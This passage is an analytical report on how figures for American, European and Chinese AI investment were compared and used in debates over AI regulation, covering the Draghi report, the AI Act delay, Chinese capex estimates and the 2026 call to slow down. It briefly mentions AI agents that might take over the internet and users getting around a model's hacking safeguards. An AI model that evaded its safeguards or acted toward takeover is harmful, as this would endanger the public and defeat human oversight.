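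The White Paper also proposed binding rules for high-risk AI, which became the basis of the AI Act. The Commission argued that people would not adopt AI they did not trust, so it saw rules as part of catching up. For the first few years, the same documents contained both an unfavorable investment comparison and a plan for stricter regulation.

The Commission had no reliable way to tell whether Europe was meeting its investment targets. The European Court of Auditors, which checks EU spending, found in 2024 that nobody had monitored AI investment systematically or settled what each country should contribute. The auditors also cited estimates that the investment gap with the United States had more than doubled between 2018 and 2020, to over €10 billion.

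### The Draghi report

In September 2024, the European Commission's *The future of European competitiveness* (2024) discussed the investment gap and the AI Act together. Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, wrote the report at the request of Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president. The Commission describes it on its web page as Draghi's "personal vision", but built its economic program for the next five years on it.

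Draghi wrote that American companies received 61 percent of global funding for AI startups, Chinese companies 17 percent and EU companies 6 percent. The EU figure seems right. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, also gives 6 percent for the first half of 2024, when the world total was more than $35 billion, though it may have used the same data.

He thought European startups attracted less venture capital because they had less use for it, since differing national rules made it hard to grow across the EU. He therefore did not see a shortage of money as the root of the problem. He counted around 100 EU laws on technology and more than 270 regulators of digital networks. As an example of excessive caution, he cited the AI Act's extra requirements for general-purpose models trained with very large amounts of computing power.

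The EU's AI Act presumes a "systemic risk" in any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, according to *AI investment*, a briefing for the European Parliament (Madiega and Ilnicki, 2024). The model's developer must then assess and reduce the risks and protect the model against cyberattack. These requirements are among the Act's main protections against severe harm.

The AI Act cannot have caused much of the gap Draghi described. It had entered into force only a month before his report, and its duties for large models did not apply until August 2025. North America was already investing five or six times as much as Europe in 2016, before anyone had proposed the law. Investors may have anticipated it from 2021, but the duties also apply to American companies that offer their models in Europe.

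Draghi's better argument was that large companies, often foreign ones, can afford to comply while young European ones cannot. This is plausible for much of EU digital law, but less convincing for this rule, because few startups can pay for enough computing to reach its threshold. DeepSeek's V3 used less than a third of that amount.

Draghi's report also compared the €256 million budget of the Pathfinder, an EU program for radically new technologies, with $4.1 billion for DARPA and $2 billion for similar American agencies. None of these budgets is only for AI, but TelecomTalk's *European Union Says Its AI Investment Is Only 4 Percent* presented all of them as AI research and falsely concluded that the EU spent 4 percent as much on it as the US did.

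Even a correct comparison of the EU and US federal budgets would be misleading. Draghi himself pointed out that only a tenth of public research spending in the EU is at EU level, while most public research spending in the United States is federal.

### How large the gap was

Industry groups have cited a newer figure. The German internet industry association eco pointed to a "tenfold difference in absolute AI investment" when it urged the EU to make competitiveness and innovation guiding principles of its digital policy. The underlying numbers appear in the European Commission's *Funding AI economy*, which reports that from 2020 to 2025 AI received 34 percent of €1.33 trillion in American venture capital and 18 percent of €252 billion in Europe.

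| Period | What the figures count | Europe | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Corporate and venture investment | €2.4 to €3.2 billion | €12.1 to €18.6 billion (North America) | €6.5 to €9.7 billion (Asia) |
| 2022 | Private investment | €10.2 billion (EU and Britain) | €44 billion | €12 billion |
| Draghi's report, 2024 | Share of AI startup funding | 6% (EU) | 61% | 17% |
| 2020 to 2025 | Venture capital for AI | €45 billion | €452 billion | not given |

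The 2022 figures are from Madiega and Ilnicki, who took them from Stanford. The rows count different things, and some include Britain, so they do not show a precise trend.

The tenfold figure is correct as a measure of AI investment, but only part of the gap is specific to AI. Total American venture capital was more than five times Europe's, so the AI gap would still have been more than fivefold if European investors had put the same share of their money into AI as Americans did. A rule about AI models can hardly explain why Europeans also invested less in biotechnology or software.

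Other reports understated the gap. In January 2026, Euronews' *The AI race* (2026) put annual AI venture investment at $60 billion to $70 billion in the United States and $7 billion to $8 billion in the EU. The American figure was probably about two years old, since it fits Stanford HAI's count for 2023. American private investment in AI more than quadrupled between 2023 and 2025.

Europe may already have passed China, one of the two rivals it was trying to catch, in private AI funding. The two were close in 2022. In 2025 venture funding for European AI companies rose to about $17.5 billion, according to Tech Policy Press' *Private investors are steering Europe's AI race*, while Stanford HAI's figures imply roughly $12 billion of private investment in China. These counts are not strictly comparable, and they leave out Chinese state funds and the capital spending of companies such as Alibaba.

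### The €200 billion announcement

Von der Leyen launched InvestAI at the Paris summit in February 2025, three weeks after Trump announced Stargate. The European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan Q&A* describes it as an initiative "to mobilise €200 billion for investment in AI". The €200 billion was the amount its sponsors hoped to raise, as were the headline figures for Stargate and the Chinese guidance funds.

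Private investors, including Blackstone, KKR and EQT, pledged €150 billion of InvestAI's €200 billion over five years through a group called the EU AI Champions Initiative. The EU added the other €50 billion, including €20 billion for four planned gigafactories, which are very large AI data centers, according to Communications of the ACM's *Can EU's €200B InvestAI Initiative Close Europe's AI Gap*. The €20 billion included private capital, because it too was to be "mobilised", with help from the European Investment Bank. The Commission said its first contributions would come from existing EU programs.

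The announcement therefore contained little public money that was clearly new. The European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* page gives a budget of €10 billion from 2021 to 2027 for AI Factories, a network of smaller computing centers. That program began before InvestAI and averages about €1.4 billion a year. The €200 billion headline figure would average €40 billion a year if spread over five years.

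It is also unclear how much of the private money was new. Tech Policy Press asks whether the investors had simply added up investments they had already planned. If venture funding for European AI had stayed at its 2025 level, it would have come to nearly €80 billion over five years, about half of the pledge. Funding had grown by roughly three quarters in a single year, so the new share could be even smaller. But firms like Blackstone also finance data centers, which venture capital figures mostly omit.

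On the day of the Paris announcement, the Commission also said it would withdraw a proposed AI liability directive, which would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to claim compensation. It said governments and Parliament were unlikely to agree on the text. Vice President Vance criticized European regulation at the summit that day, but the Commission must have prepared its list of withdrawals earlier.

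### From the action plan to the Digital Omnibus

The European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025) followed in April and mainly compared computing capacity rather than money. The Commission wrote that the EU lagged behind the United States and China in data center capacity, and set a goal of at least tripling the EU's capacity in five to seven years. Europe's shortage was real, though the United States was also far ahead of China in data center investment.

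With the plan, the Commission promised to simplify how it applied the AI Act, for example through a help desk for companies. The Irish Examiner's *EU to build AI gigafactories in €20bn push to catch up* reported that the Commission was also open to amending the law. A month later, Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that the EU was weakening democratic safeguards in the name of keeping pace with American and Chinese companies, without addressing the real obstacles to European AI.

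Pressure for a delay grew over the summer. In July the EU AI Champions Initiative, the group behind the €150 billion pledge, organized an open letter in which more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause in the rules for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. In September Draghi called for a pause in the high-risk rules.

When the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, it gave practical reasons for postponing the high-risk duties. European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards companies would use to comply, and many countries had not appointed authorities to enforce the law. Without standards, each company would have to work out for itself what the law required, which would cost more and risk mistakes.

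The proposal suggests that these reasons were sincere. The Commission wanted the duties to begin a set time after it had confirmed that standards and guidance were available, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates. A lack of standards would have been a problem even if Europe had been outspending the United States, and a government worried mainly about American spending would have had no reason to tie the delay to them.

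Under the final law, the rules for AI used in decisions such as hiring, lending and school admissions apply from December 2, 2027, a delay of 16 months. The rules for AI in products such as medical devices and machinery apply from August 2, 2028, a year later than planned. The duties for the largest general-purpose models, which Draghi had singled out, stayed in force, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. The delay mainly affects people whom an AI system might treat unfairly or injure, and has less effect on the most severe risks.

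The amendment also tightened the Act by banning "nudification" apps, which use AI to make sexual images of real people without their consent. This ban puts European developers at almost no disadvantage against American ones, so it is weak evidence about how much the race mattered.

Competition influenced the Omnibus indirectly. Draghi's report had led the Commission to make simpler rules a general aim, and the AI Act was one of many laws the Commission reopened. Some members of Parliament may have voted for the delay because of American investment. But wanting to catch up is not in itself a reason to postpone the rules. Bruegel, which opened its analysis with the EU's 6 percent share, wanted the EU to keep the period of uncertainty about the Act as short as possible. Abiri argues more generally that clear rules attract investment because companies can plan around them. A fixed new date gives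 companies some certainty, but they must now wait longer to see how regulators apply the law.

The European case only partly resembles the American ones. Europeans also cited rival investment when arguing against AI rules, but their main rival was the United States. American investment was many times larger than Europe's, so they rarely needed to exaggerate the gap. Their claim that AI rules explained the gap, or that relaxing the rules would close it, was doubtful.

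### Britain's missing law

In July 2024 Britain's new Labour government said it would seek to legislate on the most powerful AI models. In February 2025 Labour sources told reporters that ministers had delayed the bill because they wanted to align with the Trump administration and worried that regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. That summer ministers planned a broader bill instead, which would also cover copyright and take longer. They had still not introduced it in late 2026.

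The government's AI strategy of January 2025 had warned that Britain risked falling behind the United States and China. The worry about attracting companies was also an argument about competition, but it was not based on a figure for either country's spending.

Britain also offers a rough test of whether going without an AI law attracts investment. Stanford HAI put private AI investment there at $4.5 billion in 2024, about a fifth as much per person as in the United States. Britain attracted more per person than the EU, but its venture capital market was already the largest in Europe before the Commission proposed the AI Act.

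## What China spends in 2026 and the debate over slowing AI

American AI investment was so large that European politicians rarely needed to exaggerate it. By 2026 Chinese investment was also large, and company accounts documented much of it. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing*, published in September, forecast that Chinese companies would spend 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) on AI infrastructure that year, about twice as much as in 2025. The same month, the heads of several leading American AI companies called for the industry to slow down. President Trump refused, saying he wanted to keep America's lead over China.

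### What the 932 billion yuan covers

Rhodium surveyed 13 companies. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu run large cloud services. China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom are state-controlled telecom carriers, and Huawei makes telecom equipment and AI chips. Zhipu AI and MiniMax develop AI models, while GDS, VNET, RangeIDC and Aofei rent out data center space.

The forecast relies mainly on the cloud and telecom companies' stated spending plans. Companies can cut such plans during the year, but they had shown little sign of doing so by the summer. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together spent 208 billion yuan on capex in the first half of 2026, more than analysts had expected in January.

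It is not entirely clear which companies the 932 billion yuan total covers. Rhodium describes all 13 companies as listed, although Huawei is privately owned. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, is not among the 13, but Rhodium names ByteDance's enlarged spending plan as the biggest contributor to growth in 2026, so the total apparently includes it. ByteDance is also private and does not publish full accounts, so an important part of the total is hard to check.

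Rhodium's growth rate of 103 percent implies that the companies spent about 459 billion yuan in 2025. According to China Banking News, a Renmin University team led by Zhang Yu had forecast a figure close to that, 490 billion yuan, for China's technology giants and telecom carriers. Bank of America's forecast was much higher, at up to 700 billion yuan, but it included government investment. Rhodium expects spending of "over 1.2 trillion yuan" in 2027, and its figure of $193 billion corresponds to nearly 1.3 trillion yuan.

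Rhodium compares the 2026 total with about $800 billion of data center investment in the United States. China's spending is therefore about 17 percent of America's, within Rhodium's range of 15 to 20 percent.

In August, BOFIT's *Weekly Review 34/2026* (2026) had cited Rhodium for an American lead of ten to one in 2025. The two ratios must be based on different measures, so the apparent narrowing of the gap by nearly half in a year is poor evidence that China is catching up. Ten times the Chinese spending that Rhodium's growth rate implies for 2025 would be more than $600 billion, about twice what one projection had expected American companies to spend on AI that year.

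Accounting choices affect the figures even for one company in one quarter. BOFIT puts Tencent's investment in the second quarter of 2026 at 53 billion yuan, while Rhodium Group puts its capex at 59 billion. Tencent also made about 51 billion yuan of AI-related prepayments, which it recorded under operating cash flow. Counting only capex would leave out nearly half of what Tencent paid for AI that quarter, but adding the prepayments could count the same equipment twice if Tencent records it as capex on delivery.

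### Why other totals differ

In June, Goldman Sachs estimated that Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu would together spend about $100 billion on capex in 2026. It expected Amazon, Meta, Google, Microsoft and Oracle to spend more than $750 billion, which makes the Chinese total about 13 percent of the American one. Goldman left out Huawei and the telecom carriers, which probably explains most of the difference between its estimate and Rhodium's $139 billion.

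The American total also has problems. In *8000亿资本开支不是顶？*, 卜 reports that Goldman warned in an August analysis against treating the big cloud companies' capex as a measure of AI investment. These companies were already spending more than $150 billion a year before the AI boom, so some of their capex is unrelated to AI. Goldman also estimated that only about 70 percent of it goes to projects in the United States. But the figure leaves out spending by private American AI companies and all foreign companies.

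After adjusting for all of this, Goldman estimated 2026 AI investment at $581 billion in the United States and $1.02 trillion worldwide. Two other methods, one based on company profits and one on national accounts and trade data, gave similar worldwide totals. Rhodium's $139 billion is about 24 percent of the US figure. The true ratio may be lower, because Goldman subtracted 2022 spending as a baseline and Rhodium may not have.

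American spending is also growing. Eastmoney's *高盛料明年超大规模云服务商AI资本支出增长逾50%至1.2万亿美元* (2026) reports that Goldman expects the five American companies to spend $1.2 trillion on AI infrastructure in 2027. If both forecasts are right, the gap will widen from about $660 billion to about $1 trillion, even as Chinese spending grows by 39 percent.

### The case that money understates China

By Goldman Sachs's own count, Chinese data center capacity had reached 60 percent of the American level by the middle of 2025, and the bank warned against concluding that China had only a small fraction of America's computing power. It said Chinese companies needed to spend less to get there because data centers are much cheaper to build in China and the state leads a large part of the investment.

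Analysts usually measure a data center's capacity by the electric power it can supply to the equipment inside. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) counted more than 1,000 Chinese facilities one by one for SemiAnalysis and found over 24 gigawatts of capacity, compared with 56 gigawatts in the United States. That is 43 percent of the US total, lower than Goldman's estimate but far higher than any of the spending ratios.

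Published estimates of Chinese capacity differ by a factor of 15, according to Everlyn and colleagues. Capacity is hard to estimate because ByteDance, the largest tenant, and many of the landlords are privately held, and most of the documents are in Chinese. Analysts can also disagree about which projects to count. The 24 gigawatts exclude about 20 gigawatts of projects with a scheduled date and another 30 gigawatts that developers have only announced. Adding both would give China 74 gigawatts, more than the United States has, but that would wrongly compare planned Chinese buildings with existing American ones.

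Everlyn and colleagues write that China routinely completes a 100-megawatt data center in less than 12 months, at construction costs Western builders cannot match. They say it faces few of the power shortages, labor shortages and local protests that delay American projects.

Cheaper construction lowers only part of the cost, however, because chips and other hardware account for most of the cost of an AI data center. If buildings and power equipment make up a third of the total and Chinese builders halve that part, the whole data center costs a sixth less, and $139 billion buys about as much as $167 billion would in the United States. Adjusted this way, Chinese spending rises from 17 percent to 21 percent of the American level.

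Rented capacity may matter more. ByteDance occupies about a fifth of China's data center capacity and rents nearly all of that space, so its landlords pay for the buildings. Rhodium surveyed only four landlords. Two of them, GDS and VNET, received barely a third of ByteDance's and Alibaba's orders between 2024 and 2026, so Rhodium probably missed a good part of the construction. Chinese companies also rent hundreds of thousands of AI chips from Western cloud companies. The comparison counts the cost of those chips as American spending, although Chinese developers use them.

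### The state's 2 trillion yuan, or 4 trillion

Goldman's example of state-led investment was a plan to put 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) into computing networks between 2026 and 2030. Bloomberg reported the plan in June 2026, and its sources were unnamed, according to Nieuws.nl's *China bouwt landelijk netwerk van AI-datacenters* (2026). The National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, was drafting the plan, according to PCWPlus' *Kína brutális pénzt öntene az AI-adatközpontokba, de a chipek keresztbe tehetnek*. State telecom carriers such as China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of the data centers, which would form a single network by 2028.

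On July 31 the commission gave an official figure twice as large. Its spokesperson, Jiang Yi, expected 4 trillion yuan ($589 billion) of new direct investment in computing networks over the same five years, according to Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026). But Jiang said that computing investment relies "mainly on enterprise investment" and that the program would create room for private money, so the official total covers much more than government spending.

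Much of the 4 trillion yuan is probably money that Rhodium has already counted, so adding it to the companies' capex would count that money twice. Four trillion yuan over five years averages 800 billion a year, less than the 932 billion that Rhodium expects companies to spend in 2026. Rhodium's forecasts for 2026 and 2027 add up to about 2.2 trillion yuan, more than half of the five-year total. Its survey also includes the three telecom carriers. The five-year total of $589 billion is less than American companies were expected to invest in data centers in a single year.

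A deliberately generous estimate would count all of the 2 trillion yuan as government money on top of company spending. That would add about $60 billion a year and bring the Chinese total to $199 billion, or the equivalent of $239 billion after allowing for cheaper construction as above.

| Measure, 2026 | China | United States | China as a share of the U.S. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capex of the largest cloud companies (Goldman Sachs) | $100 billion | over $750 billion | 13% |
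| AI capex and data center investment (Rhodium Group) | $139 billion | about $800 billion | 17% |
| Rhodium's Chinese total and Goldman's estimate of AI investment inside the U.S. | $139 billion | $581 billion | 24% |
| The same, with generous allowances for state money and cheap construction | $239 billion | $581 billion | 41% |
| Data center capacity (Everlyn and colleagues) | over 24 gigawatts | 56 gigawatts | 43% |

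Even the generous calculation leaves China with well under half of American investment, though it excludes some state spending that also helps AI companies. Chinese power grid companies plan to invest 5 trillion yuan between 2026 and 2030, 40 percent more than in the previous five years, and AI data centers will use some of that electricity. The state also finances chip production through the Big Fund, whose three phases had 687 billion yuan in capital by Wang's figures. The fund has been raising that money since 2014, and the total is less than three quarters of what Rhodium expects companies to spend on AI infrastructure in 2026.

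### Chips, empty buildings and cash

A data center's power capacity is a poor guide to how much computing it does. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* (2026), estimates that China has about a tenth of America's computing power. If that estimate and the SemiAnalysis count are both right, a gigawatt of capacity in China provides less than a quarter as much computing as a gigawatt in America. Chinese chips are weaker, and many of China's data centers date from before the AI boom.

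Chinese government figures put the country's "intelligent computing capacity" at 2,185 exaflops in June 2026, up 177 percent in a year, according to Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026). An exaflop is a quintillion calculations per second. Chips do less precise calculations faster, so the figure depends on the precision, which Xinhua does not give. The total would equal about 2.2 million Nvidia H100 chips if it counts 16-bit calculations, or about half as many if it counts 8-bit ones. It is also a theoretical maximum, which chips in an unused or badly connected data center never reach.

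China's low spending in earlier years was partly a result of American export controls. Rhodium Group reports that Tencent's capex fell during 2025 because the company had trouble obtaining AI chips. In 2026 the Chinese manufacturer SMIC supplied more chips, and access to Nvidia's H200, which is more powerful than the chips Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, seemed to be getting easier. The doubling of Chinese capex in 2026 is therefore partly due to the United States allowing more chip sales. Citing the doubling as a reason not to regulate American AI companies overlooks export policy, which affects the gap between the two countries more directly.

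Chip supply also limits the state's plans, even if the government assigns the money on time. The draft plan called for a network using at least 80 percent domestic technology, including AI chips. The main doubt, according to the Tom's Hardware article *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid* (James, 2026), is whether Chinese factories can make enough of those chips by 2028.

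Everlyn and colleagues confirm that many Chinese data centers have empty space. Developers built them for large numbers of small customers, and they do not suit an AI company that needs a very large site. China can therefore have high vacancy and a shortage of AI capacity at the same time. An official Communist Party publication has warned against building data centers without enough demand, according to Radar Digital's *China doubles AI investment to US$ 139 billion* (2026). Yet Everlyn and colleagues found that new AI data centers were filling quickly, so vacancy in older buildings is a poor measure of demand for the new ones.

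Cash may be a longer-lasting problem. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together had 170 billion yuan left over in 2025 after paying for their operations and investments. In the first half of 2026 they were 16 billion yuan short. Their AI spending depends on profits from shopping, games and advertising, and Chinese consumers were spending more cautiously. *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's AI models together earn about $10.7 billion a year. That is less than 8 percent of the capex planned for 2026, and about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together report.

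American companies have the same problem on a larger scale. The combined free cash flow of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle fell from $191 billion in 2025 to $14 billion in the first half of 2026. They made up for it by borrowing a net $163 billion in those six months, mostly through long-term bonds. Chinese AI companies rely more on bank loans and selling shares, and the STAR 50, an index of Chinese technology shares, fell 43 percent between late July and November. Logan Wright, who co-wrote the Rhodium report, told the New York Times that financing would probably be "more decisive" than chips in the long run.

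DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said, "We simply can't afford to train the largest models." The remark is believable, even though Liang had been raising money and had a reason to stress how much DeepSeek needed. DeepSeek's two funding rounds in 2026 raised about 155 billion yuan ($23 billion), roughly half of Alphabet's capital expenditure in one quarter.

The state could fill the gap, but Rhodium expects any larger state investment to go mainly into chips rather than to the companies that develop the most advanced models. That would increase China's computing supply over several years but do little for a company like DeepSeek in the next year.

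### How speakers used China between June and September

On June 8, David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, warned that the United States could lose its lead of six to nine months over China through overregulation (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*, Fox Business). Sacks had put the lead at three to six months in January 2025, so by his own estimates it grew over a period in which California and New York passed safety laws.

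There is no agreed way to measure the American lead over China in AI. Everlyn and colleagues place China "at the frontier of the global model race", which suggests the lead is short. Six to nine months is a reasonable estimate for released models, but American companies also have stronger models that they have not released, and including those would lengthen the lead.

Three days later, at a Senate Banking Committee hearing, the chairman, Tim Scott, said the country must not let China "gain a technological edge" in AI. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, said the leading nation would set the terms of the world economy and have the military advantage. Quaggin (2026), in *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America*, described support for keeping the American lead as bipartisan. An accurate spending figure could neither confirm nor refute Scott's and Banks's claims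 about what was at stake.

At a House hearing on June 30, Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat, said that China had "overtaken the United States in total R&D spending" while the Trump administration had canceled or frozen more than 7,800 research grants (Magnier, 2026, *US must innovate faster to counter China's tech rise, lawmakers told*). Her comparison covered all research, not just AI. Like the National Science Board's 2018 forecast, it is defensible only if spending is adjusted for what money buys in each country. At market exchange rates, China spent about $500 billion on R&D in 2024, roughly half of what the United States spent.

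Castor used the comparison to defend research funding. Witnesses at the same hearing complained that state legislators had introduced more than 1,700 AI bills. Their objection was to inconsistent rules, and it would have applied regardless of how much China was spending.

In July, two opinion pieces in the Washington Examiner based their arguments on the AI race with China. Babin (2026), a Republican congressman from Texas, argued in *Trump sees the China threat* that winning depended on "smart policy, not government control". Dorsey and Wagoner (2026), in *Slowing data center construction signals the need for pro-growth reforms*, wanted the country to keep building data centers to preserve its lead. The former senators Saxby Chambliss and Kent Conrad, who had once cited the $1.4 trillion infrastructure figure to argue against AI oversight, made a similar case in September. In Roll Call's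 *Trump-Xi summit underscores risk of outright data center bans* (2026), they urged Congress to avoid "misguided panic".

The dispute over data centers overlaps only partly with AI safety policy. Communities that try to block data centers are mostly worried about electricity bills, water and farmland rather than the dangers of AI. A ban on new data centers would slow AI development, but safety rules need not restrict construction.

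### The call to slow down

On September 12, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that within six to 12 months AI might be able to coordinate swarms of agents powerful enough to take over the internet. He wanted companies to accept outside scrutiny and slow down together while safety work caught up. He argued that one company could not do this alone, so democratic governments should agree on standards and negotiate with authoritarian ones, including China. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed support.

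Trump answered the next day during a trip to Ireland, saying that the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI wins", according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). He said "we can put guardrails" but proposed none. On September 14 he called the companies' warnings "a hoax" during a phone call with Nvidia head Jensen Huang in front of a conference audience. Huang has also dismissed the risks as overblown, and his company would lose sales if AI developers slowed down. A week later Trump repeated the slogan in a post and named China as the main threat to the United States winning.

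Trump was right that the United States was ahead. American companies were investing several times as much as Chinese ones and had far more computing power. He argued, as he had in 2019 and 2025, that the country should protect its lead.

Sacks told the companies to slow down on their own if their unreleased models frightened them, and accused Amodei of wanting rules that would hold back newer competitors. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reported that Sacks also thought liability for damage should discipline companies, without a government approval process. Liability is a form of safety policy, so Sacks was not rejecting all such policy. But his advice did not address Amodei's main point, that a company loses ground to its rivals if it slows down alone. Liability also works best when a court can identify who caused the harm and the company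 can pay for it, and neither is certain after a very large disaster.

Leaders in Congress disagreed about how urgently to act. House Speaker Mike Johnson wanted "some guardrails" but said that losing America's edge over China would be a national security threat. Hakeem Jeffries, the top House Democrat, called for "decisive action now" to slow development but did not say what that action should be. Senator Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, said that America could not afford to lose to China and that safety could not be an afterthought (Yaffee, 2026, *America must win the AI race, but safety can't be an afterthought*).

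Some supporters of regulation argued that slowing American companies would slow China too. The analysis that ChinaTechNews.com summarized compared the two countries to a speedboat pulling a water skier. Chinese developers train their models partly on the outputs of American ones, a method called distillation, and Sheehan says they rely on it because their computing power is limited. If American models improved more slowly, Chinese developers would have less to copy.

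The comparison is slightly overstated, because Chinese companies also do original research. Reuters reported in November that two people familiar with Chinese developers called distillation one factor among several. During a long American pause, Chinese companies could probably close much of a six-to-nine-month gap and might then keep advancing on their own, though more slowly. Their pace would depend largely on their computing power. Accurate figures for Chinese spending therefore make a careful slowdown look less risky than the inflated ones do. Some risk remains, which is one reason Amodei wanted to negotiate with China.

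### What the American government did

The administration had already gone further than Trump's language in September suggested. In June he signed an executive order creating a voluntary framework for companies to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly ruled out a licensing requirement and, as Garekar notes, let companies decide whether they wanted a review.

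On June 12 the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5, its two most advanced models, because officials feared that users could get around the safeguards against hacking. The department used export control law because no federal law dealt specifically with the safety of AI models. Anthropic restored both models on July 1. At the government's request, OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6. An analysis in Lawfare in October called the result a licensing system in practice.

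Anthropic lost 19 days, or 7 to 11 percent of the lead Sacks had described that month. So the administration was willing to give up some time for safety when it saw a specific danger. But it acted without published standards, and in early November it was still refusing to release information about how the voluntary framework worked. A published testing rule would have given companies more certainty.

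Congress had passed no comparable law by early December. Members had put forward three major proposals, which Transformer compared on December 4. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department for advanced AI, set up evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, unlike the moratorium the House passed in 2025.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company could release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for harm to others caused by their models' unintended actions. It would also let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow, which makes it the closest of the three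 proposals to Amodei's request. Most of its measures would not start for 18 months, but Amodei expected the danger to appear within six to 12 months.

Trump told the United Nations in September that his administration rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI, but he also discussed the technology with President Xi Jinping. After the two met that month, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. Xi had called for strong regulation and oversight at a conference in Shanghai earlier in the year. Chinese support for global rules may be partly tactical, since a country that is behind gains more from a slowdown, but China has also regulated its own AI companies since 2021.

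In November the administration moved to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips in overseas data centers. Stan reports that Tencent and Alibaba warned the new restrictions would slow their growth in AI. Trump and Xi met again that month, in Shenzhen. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but did not describe them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such commitment in the written statements that followed.

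## Whether the figures changed policy

No known document shows that a figure for Chinese spending changed a decision on AI safety, and politicians rarely record which argument persuaded them. The indirect evidence comes from debates where people warned about China without citing a figure, survey experiments, a mathematical model of competing developers, and the Cold War "missile gap", where historians can compare a false estimate with the decisions that followed it.

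### Warnings about China without a figure

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. A common objection was that China would catch up. Eric Schmidt, who had chaired the National Security Commission on AI, told an Australian newspaper that a pause would simply benefit China. His objection assumed only that Chinese developers would keep working during those six months, whatever their budget. He was also objecting to an American pause, while the letter had asked for one that included "all key actors". No major laboratory paused. Rivalry among American companies is enough to explain that, since Microsoft and Google were then hurrying to add chatbots to their search engines.

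In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to assess whether such a model could cause mass casualties or similar disasters, be able to shut it down, and withhold it if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Like Schmidt's objection, this warning did not rely on a spending figure.

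Governor Newsom vetoed the bill that September in a message that did not mention China. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, even though smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it did not take into account whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, and he worried about holding back innovation. Lobbyists may have raised China with him in private. But a year later he signed SB 53, a lighter law aimed at similar models. By then DeepSeek had shown how close Chinese developers were to American ones, and Chinese state institutions had announced their trillion-yuan programs. If such news had driven his decisions, he should have been less willing to sign a safety law in 2025 than in 2024.

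In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* found only a handful of mentions of AGI in the commission's 793-page report, all of them in the sections recommending the program. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner, told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI", but the report contained no evidence for this. The commission thus proposed a crash program without showing that China had one, let alone what it cost. Congress did not create the program in 2025, so the episode is better evidence of what advocates thought they needed to prove than of what persuades legislators.

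According to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer, OpenAI's Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials in 2017 about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to compete. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". OpenAI instead raised billions from Microsoft and other investors.

Speakers have also made opposite claims about Chinese regulation when arguing against AI rules in the United States. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of congressional hearings in 2023 and 2024, quotes an executive who warned senators against "adopting regulations that China has put in place". A few months later David Sacks defended the repeal of Biden's order by saying that China would obviously not restrain its own companies. Since speakers have argued against regulation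 using either claim, the argument is unlikely to depend on how much China spends on AI.

Companies did cite figures when they wanted military spending. Transformer reports that Alexandr Wang of Scale AI told a House Armed Services subcommittee in 2023 that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. American private investment that year was more than eight times China's, so the claim could be true only of government spending, and published estimates don't establish that it was. The Pentagon's AI budget request more than doubled between 2021 and 2024, to $1.8 billion. But the Pentagon was already paying for AI before Wang testified, and had awarded Scale a $249 million deal in 2022.

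The figures may still have affected policy. By 2023 Americans had been hearing about enormous Chinese AI budgets for six years, so speakers didn't need to repeat numbers their audience already knew.

### What race messages do to public opinion

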